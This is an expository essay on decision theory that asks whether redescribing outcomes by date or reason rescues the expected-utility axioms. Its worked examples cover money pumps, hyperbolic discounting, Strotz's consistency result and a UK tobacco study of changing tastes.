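# Whether Utility May Depend on Time or Reasons, and What Expected Utility Theory Then Constrains

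## Expected utility and the question of what counts as an outcome

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. Economists use it to model markets, philosophers debate it as a theory of practical reason, and some researchers use it to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. They proved that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it assigned a number to each possible result of its choices and picked the option with the highest average, weighted by probability.

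Expected utility theory requires an agent to rank outcomes consistently, but it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Someone who walks to work on Monday and takes the bus on Tuesday might be inconsistent, or she might dislike walking in the rain, in which case walking in the rain and walking in dry weather are different outcomes. One could defend almost any apparent inconsistency in a similar way, by saying that perhaps the agent values the thing differently on another date or for another reason. Decision theorists have long disagreed about when that defence fairly describes the agent and when it is only an excuse.

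### Preference, utility and expected utility

An outcome is anything the agent's utility function assigns a number to, such as a year on a boat, £10, or a cup of tea. To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that either holds. A utility function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

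Most acts can turn out in more than one way. Suppose an act leads to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, to O₂ if it is in state S₂, and so on, and the agent gives these states the probabilities p(S₁), p(S₂) and so on. The expected utility of the act is

EU(act) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₙ)·u(Oₙ).

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses an act for which no alternative has higher expected utility. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of choosing between a year sailing the Caribbean and a year at home. The boat has an even chance of being seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has utility 200, a year on a storm-damaged one has utility 20, and a year at home has utility 100 either way. Sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than 100, so the agent should sail.

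This sum is meaningful only if the utilities represent more than the order of preference. Suppose one even gamble has outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3. So the sizes of the gaps matter, and the standard way to measure them is with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.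 If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, and if they are set at 1 and 5, it gets 4.

### The four axioms

The lottery method presupposes that the agent already evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed that assumption by starting from preferences alone. Their objects of preference are prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In what follows pA + (1−p)C stands for the prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the four axioms in roughly this form:

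- *Completeness.* For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. A good enough chance of the best prospect makes it worth risking the worst, and a bad enough chance does not.
- *Independence.* If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p other than 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

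The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. This supports continuity, which can look wrong at first because few of them think they would accept any risk of death for $10.

An agent's preferences over prospects satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks prospects by their expected utility under some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a stronger one in 1954, which derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

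A representation theorem describes an agent without implying that the agent calculates anything. Bales therefore puts the claim in "as if" form, since an AI system might satisfy the axioms with nothing inside it that corresponds to a table of utilities. Many decision theorists go further and treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, a position that Thoma calls constructivist. Constructivists hold that the boat has more utility because someone prefers it, and that it is a mistake to explain the preference by the utility. Realists, by contrast, take utility to be a psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire.

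One popular argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. In the version from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with C and pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again but is three pence poorer.

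### Splitting an outcome in two

The letters in the axioms are placeholders. To tell whether an agent has violated transitivity, we must first decide whether the A at the start of a preference cycle and the A at the end are the same outcome.

Thoma (2021) gives an everyday example in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both drinks were available both times. He also knows that she would have made the same choices even if her drink had been slightly less convenient to get, so she was not indifferent. If the outcomes are "coffee" and "tea", she strictly prefers coffee to tea and strictly prefers tea to coffee, and no utility function can represent both preferences. But on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. If the flatmate includes the meeting in the outcomes, there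 are four of them and the contradiction disappears. A single utility function can then fit both days, for example one that assigns 3 to coffee on an ordinary morning, 2 to tea on an ordinary morning, 2 to tea before a meeting and 1 to coffee before a meeting.

This is redescription, which means splitting one outcome into several by adding a feature. Here it is plainly right, and it is also useful, because the flatmate can now predict tea before the next meeting. If he had added only the date, making the outcomes "coffee on 3 March" and "tea on 4 March", he would still have removed the contradiction, but this would not have helped him predict the choice on 5 March.

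Decision theorists usually advise describing outcomes in fine detail. Savage wanted an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is too coarse if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. The description in the boat example above is too coarse by this test, since the agent would prefer a year afloat with money in the bank to a year afloat without it. In practice, people have to use coarser descriptions and hope that they lead to the same decision.

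### Three ways for utility to depend on time

The coffee drinker's behavior also shows why "her utility depends on time" is ambiguous. Suppose the flatmate had asked her on the first morning to order the next day's drink.

If she ordered tea, she ranked tea on the second day above coffee on the second day all along, and a single utility function over dated outcomes describes her on both mornings. The post *Time consistency and stationarity* has a similar example. A person likes wine now and then, but not on consecutive days. She had none yesterday and will have some in nine days, so she wants wine today but not in ten days. Although her preferences depend on the date, she will still not want wine when the tenth day comes.

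Alternatively, she might have ordered coffee for the next morning and then, having learned nothing new, insisted on tea that morning. Her utility function would then have changed, because the same fully described outcome, tea on the second day, went from below coffee in her ranking to above it. Adding the date to the outcome does not remove the change, because the description already includes the date.

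Discounting is another kind of time dependence. An agent that discounts gives an outcome less weight the further off it is, so the weight depends on the delay from now rather than the calendar date. If the discount is a constant percentage per day, each passing day raises the weight of every future outcome by the same factor, and their order stays the same. With other patterns of discounting, the order can change merely because time has passed, and then the agent also has a changing utility function.

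Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, makes these distinctions exact by giving the agent a separate preference ranking for each date on which it might be asked. The objects it ranks are payments with dates attached. Halevy defines three properties:

- The agent is *time-consistent* if it ranks two dated payments the same way whichever date it is asked on.
- Its preferences are *time-invariant* if only the delays from the moment of asking matter, as though it timed everything with a stopwatch and owned no calendar.
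- They are *stationary* if, on any one date of asking, pushing both payments back by the same interval leaves their ranking alone.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, suppose an agent is time-invariant and time-consistent, and today prefers X in one day to Y in two. Time invariance implies that ten days from now it will prefer X one day later to Y two days later. Time consistency implies that it already prefers X in eleven days to Y in twelve. Delaying both options by ten days therefore leaves its preference unchanged, as stationarity requires.

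A single utility function over dated outcomes guarantees time consistency, but not stationarity or time invariance. An agent that discounts by delay in the same way on every date is time-invariant, so it is time-consistent only if its preferences are also stationary. The wine drinker is time-consistent without being stationary or time-invariant, and there seems to be nothing wrong with her preferences. What she wants today depends on what she drank yesterday, which the description "wine, with a delay of zero days" leaves out. The post's remedy is to let preferences range over whole sequences of days, including past ones, which again redescribes the outcomes, this time by adding a larger feature.

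### Two ways for utility to depend on reasons

A similar distinction applies to reasons. Sometimes the reason for a choice is a real difference in the outcome. The drinker chooses tea before the meeting because it will leave her calm and coffee would not, so her calmness is both her reason and part of what she gets. A model that includes calmness in the outcome needs no separate entry for the reason.

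In other cases, the outcome is the same in every respect the agent cares about, and only her reason for valuing it differs. A donor might prefer giving to a hospital over giving to a museum, one month because she pictures the patients and the next because she remembers that her father worked there. A utility function represents her preferences but not her reasons for them, so as long as she still prefers the hospital, the gift to it can have the same utility in both months. If the new reason reversed her ranking and nothing else changed, treating the hospital gift as two different outcomes would misdescribe her, because her utility function would have changed.

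Thoma argues that reasons underlie the preferences that decision theory uses. She prefers coffee from her rainbow streetcar mug to tea from a plain grey one because she likes coffee better than tea, likes the streetcar mug better than the grey one, and has no stronger consideration in favour of the tea. These broad attitudes explain her detailed preference, which is all that the utility function represents.

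The line between the two cases can vary, because people sometimes care about their own motives. Someone may prefer giving a gift from affection to giving the same gift from guilt. For her, the motive is part of the outcome. So the right description of an outcome depends on what the agent cares about, which an observer who sees only the gift cannot tell.

### Preferences in behaviour and in the mind

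How much that matters depends on what a preference is. On the behavioural reading, common among economists, to prefer A to B is to choose A, or be disposed to choose it, when both are on offer. On the mental reading, which most philosophers favour, a preference is a judgement or desire that helps to explain the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the completeness axiom holds automatically if preferences are dispositions to choose, since an agent offered two options must end up with one of them, but is demanding if they are judgements, because a person may never have compared two people being literate with two others living to sixty.

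Bales adopts the behavioural reading because the aim there is to predict machines, not to credit them with minds. One advantage of this reading is its generality, since researchers have applied the same formalism to rats, pigeons and monkeys. The usual complaint is that it explains nothing, because "she chose tea because she preferred it" then means only that she chose tea because she chose it. Thoma defends the reading on the grounds that a useful model of the tea drinker's mornings must include the quality of the tea, the supply of milk, the hour and the company, and it is hard to believe that she has a mental ranking of every such combination. Thoma concedes, however, that the descriptions of the options have to fit what the agent believes or perceives about them.

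The choice of reading matters a great deal for redescription. On the mental reading, there is a fact about whether the coffee drinker cared about her nerves, so a proposed description can be false of her. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, endorse a similar warning from the philosopher James Dreier. We may be able to make sense of someone's choices by crediting her with an unusual extra preference, but this does not show that she has it. If she lacks it, her violation may be real. On a strictly behavioural reading, this check is much weaker. If she can tell two situations apart and chooses differently in them, there is little reason not to count them as two outcomes.

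### The dilemma

A theorist could refuse all such splitting. Economists often come close by attaching utility only to material goods, and as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, this lets them derive regularities such as the law of demand. But then the coffee drinker and the wine drinker contradict themselves, and anyone who cares about fairness or about avoiding risk is liable to violate the theory, though it is hard to see what any of these people is doing wrong.

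If instead any difference can make two outcomes distinct, the axioms no longer constrain preferences. Thoma gives the example of someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c. If we describe the first a as "a when the alternative is b" and the second as "a when the alternative is c", they are different outcomes and the cycle disappears. The same redescription works whatever a, b and c are, and Bales observes that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The psychologist Amos Tversky concluded in 1975, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, that without constraints on how one interprets the outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

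Allowing outcomes to be redescribed freely also undermines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because the proof requires the agent to have preferences over every lottery over outcomes. If one outcome is "tea that came about without any element of chance", a lottery with that outcome as a prize is a contradiction. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats this as a drawback of letting agents care about anything at all, since it removes both a popular way of measuring utility and a popular argument for maximising it. Several philosophers, including John Broome, have therefore looked for a rule about which differences may make outcomes distinct.

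## The trader who pays to go in a circle

Bales illustrates the money pump with a trader, and also gives her a way out. She starts with an apple. She pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She ends up with an apple again and has lost three pence.

If the outcomes are just "apple", "banana" and "carrot", her trades show that banana ≻ apple, carrot ≻ banana and apple ≻ carrot. These preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them.

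### Putting dates on the fruit

Bales fixes this by adding the time to each outcome. The first trade then shows only that she prefers a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1. The second shows that she prefers a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and the third that she prefers an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. No outcome appears in more than one of these comparisons, so they cannot form a cycle.

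To put numbers on this, suppose that at each time the fruit she then acquires is worth 2 to her and the other two are worth 1. Suppose also that a penny is worth 0.1 and that her total utility is the sum over the three times. She could stop trading at any point, which gives her four possible courses:

| Course | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make all three trades | banana, 2 | carrot, 2 | apple, 2 | −0.3 | 5.7 |
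| Stop after two trades | banana, 2 | carrot, 2 | carrot, 1 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| Stop after one trade | banana, 2 | banana, 1 | banana, 1 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| Keep the apple | apple, 1 | apple, 1 | apple, 2 | 0 | 4.0 |

By her own lights, going round the circle is the best thing she can do.

Even when outcomes are dated, the trader can pay too much to go in a circle. If a penny were worth 0.8 to her, each swap would still look worthwhile on the day, because it raises the value of the fruit in her hand by 1. But the full circle would score 3.6, which is less than she would get by keeping the apple. An observer would have to know her utilities to show that she had made a mistake. If he saw only the trades, he could always suppose that she cares less about pennies.

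### Taxi rides and pizza slices

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued against cyclic preferences using an example with three Californian cities. In Yudkowsky's retelling in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

But someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose has good reason to pay for those rides. She wants to be in different places at different times, and she would be worse off if she stayed put.

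Yudkowsky's own example is harder to excuse. A customer who is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the pineapple slice arrives, he switches to onion and then back to mushroom, both for free. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does strictly better, in this case keeping the mushroom slice and the penny. The commuter's travels give her a day's work in San Francisco and a weekend in San Jose, but the customer never tastes the pineapple or the onion. The fruit trader's defence also depends on her benefiting from each fruit while she has it. If she only wanted something to eat at time 3, the banana and the earlier carrot would be worth nothing to her, and she would have spent three pence on an apple she already had.

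Block and Barnett (2012), in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, think the trader needs no such excuse. They are Austrian school economists and follow Ludwig von Mises, a founder of the school's modern form, who argued that a person never performs two acts at the same time. Their response to someone who prefers an apple to a banana at one time, a banana to a carrot at the next and a carrot to an apple at a third is "so what". They compare the trader to an American who pays $5 to change his money into Canadian dollars for a trip, cancels the trip, and pays another $5 to change it back. He has lost $10 by going in a circle, but few people would call him irrational.

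The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the traveller did not know that he would cancel, whereas a trader may know all three offers from the start. Block and Barnett reply that a person who stays on the money pump until all his money is gone demonstrates that he prefers losing it. But then no conduct could count against transitivity, which is a problem even for a purely descriptive science. Block and Barnett themselves cite a 1990 experiment by Bradbury and Ross, in which the rate of intransitive choices fell from 83% among four-year-olds to 37% among eleven-year-olds and 13% among adults. If we put a date on every option, the rate is zero at every age, and we lose an interesting finding about how children develop.

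### Three shirts for the same Monday

Some preference cycles remain even when each option is dated. A commenter on the post *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines someone who prefers a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. Like the commuter, this person gets what he pays for. But suppose that for next Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He starts with a ticket for a red shirt that day, trades it for a yellow-shirt ticket, trades that for a green-shirt ticket, and then pays $1 to get the red-shirt ticket back. He has lost a dollar and will wear the same shirt that Monday as he would have without trading.

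Adding the date doesn't help him, because all three options already have the same date. For a single utility function to represent his preferences, red on Monday would have to be worth less than itself. The commenter notes that this argument assumes his earlier trades don't change how much he likes an outcome. If he enjoys trading tickets, he has paid a dollar for that enjoyment.

Refuting the defence by dates therefore requires finding a cycle among options for one date in the preferences an agent holds at one moment. A single observed sequence of trades can't establish this, because each trade takes place at a different moment, when the agent faces only one of the three pairs. If the shirt owner traded on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, his trades would fit two explanations equally well: his preferences were cyclic all along, or his utility function changed because he twice changed his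 mind about what to wear on Monday.

On the behavioural reading of preference, there is a fact about what he would have chosen on Tuesday from the other two pairs, but we can't learn it from the sequence alone. We could ask him, or have him mark his choice from all three pairs on one form and then give him what he marked for a pair drawn at random. We could also repeat the offers, if we assume that his tastes don't change in between. Block and Barnett accept that truly simultaneous choices, if anyone could test them, would make the money pump "a major, perhaps fatal, problem" for their school.

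### Redescription in both directions

The economist Paul Anand drew a more radical conclusion from the freedom to redescribe. He proved that any intransitive behaviour can be redescribed as transitive, and any transitive behaviour as intransitive, a result he called a translation theorem.

The dated fruit illustrates the first half. To illustrate the second, suppose a shopper picks a banana over an apple and later a carrot over a banana. These choices are consistent. Now suppose the seller held the banana in his left hand both times and the other item in his right. If we describe the outcomes as "the item on the left" and "the item on the right", she strictly prefers left to right the first time and right to left the second, so the same choices become inconsistent.

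Anand inferred that we can count an observation for or against transitivity as we please, unless we agree beforehand on what counts as the same outcome. He rejected letting the agent's own concerns decide this, because a theorist who may add whatever the agent turns out to care about to the description of an outcome can no longer test the axiom. In *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, Anand (1993) also argues that rationality does not require transitive preferences.

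The theorem shows that behaviour is transitive or intransitive only under a description, but not that all descriptions are equally good. The shopper doesn't care which hand holds the fruit, and we could check this by having the seller switch hands, while the commuter does care whether it is a working day, and we could check that by looking at what she does on a public holiday. These checks use evidence from other choices, so the description doesn't just explain away the one choice that caused trouble. Anand's worry applies fully only when we have no such evidence, as when we have watched a trader go round only once.

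### A money pump with a single payment

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that cyclic preferences are irrational. He stipulates that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, that she knows in advance every offer she will face, and that her preferences stay constant. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a trader with dated tastes like those in the table, but to someone whose preferences are still cyclic under these stipulations. An example is a trader who will eat one of three foods this evening, and who prefers carrot to banana, banana to apple and apple to carrot for that meal.

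Gustafsson concedes that the usual money pump doesn't work on the trader if she thinks ahead. Suppose only the last of the three trades costs a penny. She can predict she will pay to swap the carrot for the apple if she gets the carrot. If she accepts the second trade, she will therefore end up with the apple less a penny, and she prefers the banana to that. So she takes the banana at the first trade, refuses the second, and has something she prefers to the apple she started with. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called backward induction.

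Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that the payment comes first. The trader again starts with the apple:

1. She may pay a penny to keep the apple, which ends the dealing.
2. If she declines, she may swap the apple for a carrot, which also ends the dealing.
3. If she declines again, she may swap the apple for a banana or keep it for free.

At the third offer she would take the banana, because she prefers it to the apple. So at the second offer she is in effect choosing between a carrot and a banana, and she would take the carrot. At the first offer, then, she is in effect choosing between the apple less a penny and a carrot. She prefers apples to carrots, and Gustafsson assumes that any strict preference survives some small payment. If a penny is small enough, she pays it, even though she could have kept the apple for free by declining all three offers.

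In this version, the trader acts only once, so she can't defend herself by pointing out that no two acts are simultaneous, provided she expects her preferences to last through the later offers. We also need not assume that she would trust her own judgement after an earlier blunder, because the choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing at once. But an observer would see only someone paying a penny to keep an apple. To know that she paid because her preferences were cyclic, he would have to know what she would have done at two offers she never reached.

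She could still redescribe the outcomes and say that she prefers a carrot to "the apple less a penny, when I could have kept the apple for free". Gustafsson replies that such redescription needs a limit. He proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it does here, where the only difference is the missed chance of a free apple. His defence therefore depends on a view about which differences a rational agent may care about.

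Gustafsson also says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects, or that anyone is likely to meet these offers. He assumes that preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. That may be right about rationality, but it gives us little reason to predict that real agents will lack cyclic preferences.

### Whether an agent must want to be steady

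Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions whether even a trader whose preferences are truly cyclic has to give them up. Thoma takes decision theory to be about instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are. The money pump is supposed to show that cyclic preferences are a bad means to the agent's ends. Thoma contends that this argument fails if those ends are simply the agent's preferences over whole outcomes. According to Thoma, being pumped is a failure because it frustrates some more basic desire, such as the desire for money, without serving any other.

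But if basic desires are what count, the trader can protect them in more than one way. She could adopt acyclic preferences. She could keep the cycle but refuse one crucial trade, even though she prefers what is on offer. Or she could change her preferences while the exploiter is around and return to the cycle when he has gone. All three save her the pennies, but with the second and third she would be disposed to choose differently from one occasion to the next. Thoma concludes that the core requirements of decision theory, including transitivity, bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts, and that instrumental rationality is more permissive for everyone else.

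Gustafsson would not accept this refusal as a solution. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available, so an agent who turns down the option she prefers makes a further mistake. Thoma denies that an agent must follow her preferences when they serve her desires badly. If Thoma is right, the fruit trader may let her choices vary with the date for no reason, as long as she doesn't mind being changeable and takes care not to lose money. Many people do mind, because they make plans and want to be able to carry them out. For them, the requirement of consistency comes from that wish, and we would need evidence that a given agent has the wish before using transitivity to predict what she will do.

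### The least change in taste

Economists who study spending have to interpret records of what people bought at different prices while this dispute is still unsettled. Tastes do change over the years, but a theory that allows any change in tastes could explain any set of purchases. One way to allow for change while avoiding this problem is to ask how *much* tastes must have changed to explain the records.

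Suppose the trader's tastes for bananas and carrots are fixed, only her taste for apples can change, and each swap must be worth its penny to her when she makes it. At time 1, an apple must be worth at least 0.1 less than a banana. A carrot must be worth at least 0.1 more than a banana, and at time 3 an apple must be worth at least 0.1 more than a carrot. The smallest rise in the value of an apple that explains the circle is therefore 0.3, the value of the three pennies. A change of taste can explain any number of laps, but her taste for apples must fall and rise again for each further lap.

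Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, applied this idea to tobacco in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000. Over those years, tobacco became more expensive relative to other everyday goods, and people learned more about its dangers. The researchers examined whether the price rise alone could explain why people smoked less.

The method starts from what a purchase reveals. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it likes the first at least as well. With fixed tastes, it should not later buy the second basket at prices where the first would have been cheaper. Adams and colleagues relax this by giving the household in year t the utility function

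uₜ(q) = v(q) + αₜq₁,

where q is the basket, q₁ is the amount of tobacco in it, and v is the same in every year. Only αₜ changes, and it raises or lowers the value of each extra unit of tobacco. A fall in αₜ works like a tax: a smoker who comes to value each packet £1 less will buy as though the price had gone up by £1.

They then prove that the hypothesis that the taste for one good has changed is vacuous on its own. For any record of prices and purchases in which the amount of tobacco differs from year to year, some series of values for αₜ will fit. The proof makes the taste-adjusted price of tobacco so high that baskets rank by how much tobacco they contain, and a ranking by quantity cannot contain a cycle.

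To get content back, they look for the smallest change that will do. For every pair of years s and t, the figures must satisfy

vₛ − vₜ + αₜ(q₁ₛ − q₁ₜ) ≤ λₜpₜ·(qₛ − qₜ),

where pₜ stands for the prices in year t and λₜ for the utility of an extra pound. The left side is what the household would gain, by its tastes in year t, from having year s's basket instead of its own. The right side is the value of the extra money that basket would have cost. Among all the solutions, a computer finds the one with the smallest sum of squared α's, measured from a base year.

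The data came from the Family Expenditure Survey, which covers about 7,000 households a year, and the study used every second year. It followed people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980, and split them into those who had left school by 15 and those who had stayed longer. Within each group, it took the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of the share of spending that went on tobacco, and called them light, moderate and heavy smokers. Rising incomes can hide a change in tastes, so Adams and colleagues estimated what each group would have bought on a budget just large enough for the previous period's basket. These are the estimated shares of that budget spent on tobacco:

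| Group | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Left school by 15, light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Left school by 15, moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Left school by 15, heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Stayed longer, light smokers | 1.3% | 0% |
| Stayed longer, moderate smokers | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Stayed longer, heavy smokers | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The rise in price could not by itself explain the fall in any of the six groups. Tastes moved further away from tobacco among the more educated, but the difference between the education groups was statistically significant only for light and moderate smokers. When the researchers also divided people by how much they drank, they found that heavy smokers who drank heavily had hardly changed their taste for tobacco at either level of education. The difference by education fits a 1996 survey in which 83.3% of more educated people and 72.4% of less educated people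 said that smoking causes heart disease. Adams and colleagues leave a formal test of the link between such beliefs and tastes to later work.

The result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the purchase data. The survey covered different households each year, so one assumption is that the heavier smokers in each education group remained the heavier smokers. Another is that all of the change was in tobacco. The method also finds the smallest change that fits the data, so the real change may have been larger.

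We also can't tell from the purchases whether anyone's utility function changed. The smokers of 1980 may already have ranked a cigarette in 2000 below the other things they could buy with the money that year, or they may have ranked it above those things and reversed the ranking later. To find out, someone would have had to ask them in 1980 to choose for 2000, and then ask them again in 2000.

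## The chooser who reverses as a reward comes near

People sometimes make a plan and then drop it as the date approaches, even though they have learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a common example. Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

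This reversal occurs if a chooser values an amount A, due in D days, at A/(1 + 0.25D). On day 0, $100 on day 30 is worth 100/8.5 = 11.76 to her, and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/8.75 = 12.57, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100, but the $110 is still a day away and worth only 110/1.25 = 88, so she takes the smaller sum. The two payments are equally valuable to her on day 24, when each is worth 40, and after that she prefers the smaller one.

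Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve. A one-day wait lowers a payment's value to her by 20% if the wait starts now, but by less than 3% if it starts in thirty days. The extra $10 can offset a loss of up to about 9%, so it is enough to make her wait only when the wait starts in thirty days.

The chooser ranks the same two dated outcomes one way on day 0 and the opposite way on day 30, so her utility function changes.

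### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

A dealer can profit from this. Suppose she holds a voucher for $100 on day 30. On day 0 the dealer offers to exchange it for a voucher for $110 on day 31, for a fee of 50 cents. The exchange is worth about 81 cents to her, so she accepts. On day 30 he offers to exchange the new voucher for $100 in cash, for a fee of $10. The cash is worth $12 more to her than the voucher, so she accepts. She has the same $100 on day 30 that she would have had if she had refused both offers, but she has paid $10.50 in fees.

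If she foresees the second exchange, she will refuse the first and keep her money. But foresight doesn't always help. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, with Wednesday close, she values it at only 0.2. On Monday she can give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, and on Tuesday she can give up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday.

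| Offers Alice accepts | Wednesday | Thursday | Value to her on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 |

On Tuesday she will accept the offer regardless of what she did on Monday, because by then she values 40 units on Thursday only as much as 8 on Wednesday. If she knows this on Monday, her real choice is between 90 and 86, so she accepts Monday's offer too. She ends up with 50 units each day, though she could have had 60 each day.

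### Samuelson's sum and Strotz's result

The formula with 0.25 in it is one version of a more general model, discounted utility, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. According to Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson was mainly trying to find a unique measure of utility, and choice over time came in only as a means to that. The model values a stream of rewards by a weighted sum. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period from now, and so on, the value of the stream is

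V = d₀r₀ + d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …,

where each weight d depends only on the delay. The weights usually fall as the delay grows.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best plan by such a sum will stick to it when free to reconsider. He first separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. A person might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because of how far away the date is, or because it is his birthday. The birthday will matter as much when it arrives as it did months before, but the distance to it shrinks every day.

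In Strotz's model, someone has a fixed stock to consume over a period, and she weights the value of consumption on each date by how far away that date is. Her best plan spreads the stock so that a little extra consumption would have the same weighted value on every date, since otherwise she could gain by moving some from one date to another. When she reconsiders later, the remaining dates are closer, so their weights have changed. The old plan is still best only if those weights have kept the same proportions to one another. Strotz proved that this requires a constant discount rate, so that the weight for a delay of t periods is kᵗ for some constant k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same whether she judges it in 1956 or in 1957.

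For example, suppose a payment loses 10% of its value to the chooser for each day of delay. When the $100 is due at once, she values it at 100 and the $110 at 99. When the $100 is thirty days away, she values them at 4.24 and 4.20. The ratio is the same, so she prefers the $100 throughout. If the loss were only 5% a day, she would prefer the $110 throughout. Discounting by a constant percentage per day is called geometric discounting, or exponential discounting when time is continuous.

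### Students who chose twice

The reversal shows that the hyperbolic chooser lacks two of the properties that Halevy distinguished. She isn't stationary, because on day 0 she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. She isn't time-consistent either, because on day 30 she prefers the $100 due that day to the $110 due on day 31. But she is time-invariant, because she applies the same formula to delays whatever the date.

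Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a chooser is stationary and time-invariant, and on day 0 prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. By stationarity, she also prefers $110 tomorrow to $100 today. By time invariance, she will have that same preference on day 30, so she keeps to her plan, as time consistency requires. Now suppose she is stationary and time-consistent, and on day 0 prefers $110 tomorrow to $100 today. By stationarity, she also prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, and by time consistency she will still prefer it when day 30 arrives. On both dates, then, she prefers $110 the next day to $100 immediately, as time invariance requires.

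Many experimenters had questioned people on a single day about near and distant payments. When the answers violated stationarity, the experimenters inferred that those people would later change their minds. That inference assumes time invariance. Halevy tested the assumption by asking first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose again after four weeks.

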